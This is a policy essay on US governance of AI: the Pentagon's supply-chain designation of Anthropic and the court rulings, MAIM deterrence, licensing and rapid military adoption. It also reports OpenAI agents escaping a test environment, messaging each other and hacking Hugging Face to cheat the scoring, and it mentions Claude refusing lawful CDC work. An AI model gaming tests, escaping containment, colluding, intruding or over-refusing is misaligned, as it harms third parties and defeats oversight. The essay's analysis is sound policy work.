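US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

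That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare by itself and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

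Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

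Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. It said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or are beyond what the technology can safely do.

The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. As written, this ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude even to answer questions about holiday pay. Hegseth still expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

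Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, one under each law. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 designation and Trump's directive, and in Washington over the section 4713 designation. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in California, and the government gave notice of an appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the Department of War during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department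 of War*.

Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. She also held that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage or subversion. The department's risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assigned the task to the under secretary for intelligence.

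The government's explanation had also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. The evidence showed that the company had no access to a model once the department had installed it, and government lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

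On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's section 4713 designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build in limits on work the military considered necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

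The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude as "manipulation" of the product. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not a supply chain risk under the 2018 law.

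The courts interpreted different statutes, so their rulings on supply chain risk can both stand. They disagreed more directly about Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process, while the Washington majority rejected both claims.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies | Lin barred most of the agencies in the case from carrying it out |
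| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company that does business with the military | Lin struck it down; the government conceded it had no basis in statute |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Section 4713 designation | The department and contractors working for it | The Washington court upheld it |

The department can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work. An aircraft manufacturer can still use Claude for tasks unrelated to defence. The Washington ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of government.

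On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

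### The best case for each side

The department's best argument is that soldiers must know before a battle whether their equipment will do what they ask. Claude's training can lead it to refuse lawful tasks, as happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nobody showed that it had acted maliciously, but a delay that is annoying in an office could kill people in a military operation. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits.

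Another argument, based on democratic accountability, is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

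Anthropic's best argument is that the government did not need the designation, because it could buy from someone else. The department had accepted these limits for months without calling them a security risk, and had given the company a top secret clearance after an 18-month review. The department's later conduct also did not fit its warnings. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. By April, news reports said the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

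Anthropic also argues in its petition that the D.C. Circuit majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Software makers routinely limit what their products can do. If any deliberate limit counts as manipulation, officials could threaten to exclude a supplier during an ordinary contract dispute.

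The department's need for reliable tools is a good reason to replace Claude in military systems but a poor reason to make contractors cut every commercial tie with Anthropic, and the government no longer defends that order. It is harder to determine what Congress meant in 2018. "Any person" is plainly broader than "adversary", which supports the department. But "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", which supports Anthropic, because a limit that a supplier discloses in advance is unlike a hidden defect.

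### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord has no legal force.

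A company can therefore leave or ignore the accord without being fined. But if it falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, the Federal Trade Commission can act against it for deception. The accord also cannot protect rivals from antitrust law if they agree to slow development together. A voluntary agreement under Title VII could give them a defence, but only if officials approved and supervised it.

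On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. The White House says its AI task force will protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, but Geller found that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force. The announcement did not give the force power over companies, so it has to persuade them or ask an agency with legal authority to act.

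Congress may turn some of these promises into legal requirements. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues describe several plans for the new session. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. That power would cover even developers with no government contracts, to whom procurement laws don't apply in the same way.

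### Whether calling AI essential gives the state more control

People who fear designation argue that once officials call AI essential, they will claim a right to direct it. The February meeting supports this fear, because Hegseth described Claude's value to the military and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it on his terms. Thayer makes a similar argument, that a supplier should keep less control when its product is critical to a mission.

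The Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. If the president designated AI as critical infrastructure, officials could more easily justify ordering a developer to serve hospitals or power companies before other customers.

But the Act has its own definition of critical infrastructure, which does not require a sector to be on the official list. The Act also covers military programmes and homeland security, so a president could probably already use it for AI. The exclusion laws apply to ordinary suppliers of information technology. The Commerce Department did not need either label when it shut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June.

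A label would therefore add little legal power. It would mainly affect judges, who may defer more readily once officials have declared a service vital, and companies, which may give in because they expect to lose. Lin treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against the designation, since officials had been ready to call Anthropic essential days before they called it a danger. Formally classing AI as critical infrastructure could therefore also limit the government, by making such a contradiction harder to explain in a future case.

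### Public ownership

Some people want the government to own advanced AI instead of bargaining with companies. Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, called for nationalisation in a 2023 *Politico* essay. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made the more limited proposal that the government build its own models and regulate private developers like utilities. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government-led project but expected companies to take part, much as defence contractors do.

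The government would almost certainly need a new law to take over an AI developer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The part of the Defense Production Act that once let presidents requisition property has lapsed. The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for each of the leading developers. Congress took control of nuclear material in 1946, but the government had built that industry itself, so it did not have to buy out private investors.

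If the government paid to take over an AI company, it could own the weights and data centres, but it would still need the staff. It could not force researchers to stay, and they could take much of what they know to another company or country. Building a public model would avoid the cost of a takeover, though the government would have to compete for the same people and chips. It could also buy a minority share, as it did in 2025 when it took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel. A minority share in an AI developer might give officials some influence, but it would not by itself let them decide how the company trains its models.

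## Doctrines that could follow, tested on the same cases

However a government classes AI, it still has to decide what to do when something goes wrong. Four doctrines would lead to different responses: resilience, denial and deterrence, licensing, and rapid adoption. Resilience is useful in the widest range of cases, but only a rule on how developers control their own systems would have dealt with the cause of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

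| Doctrine | Main premise | What it protects | Whom it restricts | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Failures and attacks will happen, and dangerous abilities will spread | Essential services and the public | Almost nobody | Operators, software makers and many public agencies |
| Denial and deterrence | A rival with dominant AI, or a terrorist with dangerous AI, is an intolerable threat | The balance of power | Rival states, chip buyers and holders of dangerous weights | Intelligence agencies, armed forces and export officials |
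| Licensing | Some models are too dangerous to train or release without permission | The public | Frontier developers | A regulator with inspectors |
| Rapid adoption | Falling behind a rival is worse than using imperfect AI | Military advantage | Officials who slow projects, and suppliers that limit lawful uses | The defence department |

### Resilience

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case for resilience. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI.

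One definition of resilience is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Under this definition, a government should make shocks less likely to cause harm and limit the damage when they do. The theft of a model's weights and the release of an open-weight model are both shocks, because neither hurts anyone until somebody misuses the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

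- protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy
- building knowledge, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government
- defences that help whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that suit a controllable technology, such as encouraging open models and having several regulators instead of one.

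They admit that the last group of measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

They also argue that limiting who can have powerful AI makes a country more fragile. Dependence on a few suppliers lets one attack spread widely, as computer worms did through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on keeping models secret may also neglect its other defences, leaving it with little protection when the secret gets out.

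The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not of the danger. He thinks AI is different because it can develop harmful abilities that even its developers did not expect. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) concedes that an attacker can do harm without the slow reorganisation a business needs. But it points out that automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The change was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

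*AI is not normal technology* objects more to the reasoning than to the policy. It argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. It still accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, because strengthening defences is more urgent when a technology is abnormal.

Resilience is hard to put into practice. A president can restrict one company with an order, but repairing the computers of every hospital and water utility takes money and work from thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan give this as one reason governments have neglected resilience. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) presents resilience as a core part of competing in AI. This framing may persuade officials who would otherwise think resilience slows the country down.

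### Denial and deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, give the best-known argument for denial and deterrence. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens every other state, because it can dominate them if it succeeds, and they may all suffer if it loses control of its AI.

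Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start by spying and could go on to covert sabotage, open cyber attacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

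MAIM depends on large AI projects being easy to disrupt. A developer could bury its data centre, but MAIM's proponents estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage the project.

The paper applies denial mainly to terrorists and small hostile states, which it considers harder to deter. It recommends that governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect the weights of dangerous models, and encourage developers to block harmful requests. It also recommends that the United States compete by making more chips at home and using AI in its armed forces.

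*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but argues that it would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently, and that it could lead to military escalation. The paper also argues that if AI projects became hard to sabotage by computer, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. States could agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, improve their cyber weapons so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They could also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was obeying the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues call this last idea speculative.

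The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a country to act in advance, based on what its spies think a computer is doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 20 large AI projects and one is threatening. Intelligence agencies correctly identify a threatening project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 percent of the time. On average they will flag 0.9 threatening projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the sabotage would hit harmless projects. Inspections that cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent would lower that share to about 17 percent, so MAIM needs inspections far more than it needs better weapons.

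### Licensing

Under licensing, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a frontier model, and inspectors could check the developer's work. The best-known call for licensing came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to take a licence away.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The Leadership Now Project's plan to let the government halt dangerous deployments is milder, because a developer could go ahead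 unless an official stopped it.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for keeping the government's options open. It considers AI that transforms society a real possibility within ten years, and says nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. It also thinks a technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight. These are good reasons to hire experts and collect information now, but weaker reasons to require licences before officials know how to judge an application.

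Kapoor and Narayanan object that licensing restricts companies because of harm that other people might do later. They also expect licensing to expand, because officials trying to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would have to control open-weight models and perhaps online access to closed ones, then lower the threshold as training became cheaper. They ask supporters where they would stop. Congress could respond by limiting the law to models that show a named dangerous ability in tests, and by having it expire unless Congress votes to renew it.

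When a developer needs the licence also matters. Reactor owners need permission before they operate, because a reactor can do harm without anyone selling it. If an AI developer needed permission only to release a model, it could still train a dangerous one and use it internally.

### Rapid adoption

The clearest statement of the rapid adoption doctrine is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins".

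Hegseth told the department to get new models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, the demand that led to the dispute with Anthropic. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it affects their missions.

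According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". He has a reasonable point about slow approvals, since a soldier may be safer with a good tool today than a perfect one in three years. Using a system also reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. But this argument is stronger for a program that summarises reports than for one that proposes targets, because the first sign of a fault in a targeting program may be dead civilians. Civilian operators face a similar choice, and Pendleton and colleagues want them to build in safeguards before AI becomes too costly to change.

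One part of the memorandum would also help with resilience. Hegseth wants contractors to build systems from parts that others can replace without the main contractor's help. If one supplier's model fails, the military could switch more quickly to another.

### Where the two labels conflict

A government that treats AI as critical infrastructure has reason to share information about threats widely, but if it also treats AI as dual-use, it has reason to keep some of that information secret. Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into a common type of hospital server. Hospitals need to know quickly, but a full explanation would also help criminals. Officials can reduce the conflict by sending every hospital the patch and the signs of an attack, while giving the technical details only to the people who write the patch.

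The labels also conflict over computing capacity. Spare data centres help a country keep services running, but a company from a rival country might rent them, or a developer might use them to train a more dangerous model. A government can deal with these problems by checking customers and testing new models, so it doesn't have to stop building.

Backup providers create a harder conflict, because they reduce outages but can increase the risk of theft. Suppose each AI provider is offline 1 percent of the time. A hospital with one provider loses service for about 88 hours a year. With two providers whose failures are unrelated, it loses all service for only about 53 minutes. But if each company that holds a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of having its weights stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft rises from 2 percent with one company to almost 10 percent with five.

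However, the hospital's backup doesn't have to be a frontier model. An older one may be good enough to check prescriptions for a day, and it adds little danger if anyone can already download something similar. Governments can therefore encourage many suppliers of ordinary models and still limit the number of companies that hold the most dangerous ones.

Deterrence also conflicts with critical infrastructure status over whether to fortify data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify large AI projects, because a protected project would be harder to deter. A critical infrastructure programme would fortify them, a step the United Arab Emirates is considering. A government could protect the centres that serve hospitals and banks while leaving remote training sites exposed, but only if developers kept training separate from those services.

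### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. No person had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main cause was a research model that the company never intended to release. The model was running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

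The agents were trying to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents searched other organisations' systems for answers instead of giving up.

The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that, by METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and spent the following days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

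The attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI found that many agents already had the right answers but were trying to pass an extra check that its scoring program did not perform. Some agents' written reasoning described the attack as probably unauthorised. One agent paused, then another messaged it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The first unauthorised internet access came on 26 May, and one team noticed such access later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI found out when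 it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The outside investigation was useful but narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The researchers could therefore check what the agents did that week, but not why OpenAI failed to act on the warnings in May.

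The incident fits neither label well. OpenAI says it did not affect customer data or the availability of its products, so the public did not lose an essential service. OpenAI had not sold the research model or sent it abroad, so export controls would not have helped. The model's hacking ability was dual-use, but the problem was that OpenAI had lost control of a system it had built itself.

### The four cases compared

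The table shows what each doctrine would have a government, company or military do.

| Case | Resilience | Denial and deterrence | Licensing | Rapid adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | Warn likely victims and repair the flaws the model could exploit | Secure the weights beforehand; afterwards, keep chips from the thief | Require strong security before training; suspend a careless developer's licence | Move the military to a newer model |
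| A developer plans to publish an open-weight model with strong hacking skills | Help defenders use it and repair their systems | Stop publication | Test it, then delay or refuse permission | Use it if it is the best available |
| An attack disables a large data centre | Switch to another site or to manual work | Limit sabotage to threatening AI projects and spare ordinary services | Little, unless the licence requires a backup plan | Switch suppliers and add capacity |
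| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Help Hugging Face detect the attack and limit the damage | Little; a rival might treat the loss of control as a reason for sabotage | Inspect the test environment first, if the licence covers internal work | Little; pressure for speed leaves less time to find such behaviour |

Denial is most useful against the theft of weights, because nobody can get a copy back from a thief who hides it. But it conflicts with deterrence under MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program, and MAIM depends on states being able to exploit such weaknesses. To serve both doctrines, a developer would need security that stops terrorists and criminal groups but lets in foreign intelligence agencies. That would be very hard to maintain, especially if an agency's tools leaked. Developers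 should therefore protect their weights as well as they can, even if that weakens MAIM.

Resilience matters more after the theft. Hospitals and utilities can still repair their systems, but they need to do so before the thief finds a way in. A licence condition would help earlier by requiring the developer to prove its security before it has anything worth stealing.

The doctrines differ most on the open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor think open models can give defenders better tools and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues think it reckless to publish the weights of the most advanced models when terrorists could use them. Stopping publication would also require changing US export law, which does not restrict published weights.

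A compromise is possible on this case. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare if officials run them well. A licensing agency could use the same tests to delay a model for a few months. The two sides would still disagree about whether the delay should be compulsory, and about what to do if the model remained dangerous after the delay. The delay should be compulsory for the most dangerous models, because a developer that refused to wait would leave defenders no time to prepare.

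A doctrine of rapid adoption gives the military a reason to favor open-weight models, because once it has downloaded one, the supplier cannot shut it off or enforce limits through an online service. But enemies can download the same model, so the military gains an advantage only if it uses the model better than they do.

Resilience is the best doctrine for the disabled data centre. A second site helps whether the cause is a missile, a fire or a bad software update, so a bank doesn't have to wait for investigators to identify it. A licence to train models would do little for the bank's customers. Rapid adoption could help if the military can switch suppliers, but it could also leave more military work dependent on the building that failed.

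The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argued that an AI system would have to work reliably in less important tasks before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. OpenAI had not trusted these agents with anything outside the test, but the agents did harm anyway. But ordinary security work helped end the incident, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that misbehaving AI is an engineering problem.

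The incident also gives reason to doubt the Department of War's 30-day target. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access, even though it had built the model and could read the model's written reasoning. Military testers would usually know less about a new model and have less time. They could still use it for office tasks within 30 days, but they should test it for longer before connecting it to weapons or sensitive networks.

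### A rule for developers' control of their own systems

Existing reporting rules cover the Hugging Face incident poorly. CISA's planned rule is written mainly for the victims of cyber attacks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report some safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, though only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the attack met neither condition.

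LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's reporting duty has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it according to its purpose so that such incidents don't go unreported. But the Act's model rules mainly apply once a company puts a model on the EU market, and OpenAI kept this one internal. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the rules might apply in their case.

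A better rule would require three things of frontier developers, whether or not either label applied to AI:

- Before they train or test a model that may have dangerous skills, they isolate it from outside systems and have someone watch what it does.
- If it gets unauthorised access to the internet or to another organisation's computers, they stop the run and tell the government within 72 hours, even if nobody has been harmed.
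- If it breaks into someone else's systems, independent investigators can examine the company's records and choose which dates to cover.

OpenAI's staff noticed the internet access in late May, so the second duty would have required the company to report it by about the start of June, more than five weeks before the main attack. A report alone would not have stopped the agents, but a regulator could have asked whether they could still reach the internet.

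METR has proposed something close to the third duty. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst, with outside researchers doing or reviewing the work. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so investigators would need to focus on the serious ones. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wants Congress to consider making investigations compulsory above a set level of severity, with access like the National Transportation Safety Board's after a plane crash. Compulsory access is better, because OpenAI was able to decide which week the researchers examined.

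The main risk is that developers would test less to avoid having anything to report. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring tests for dangerous skills and by not punishing companies for incidents they report promptly. It would also have to apply the rule to training, because OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages during training, two months before the attack.
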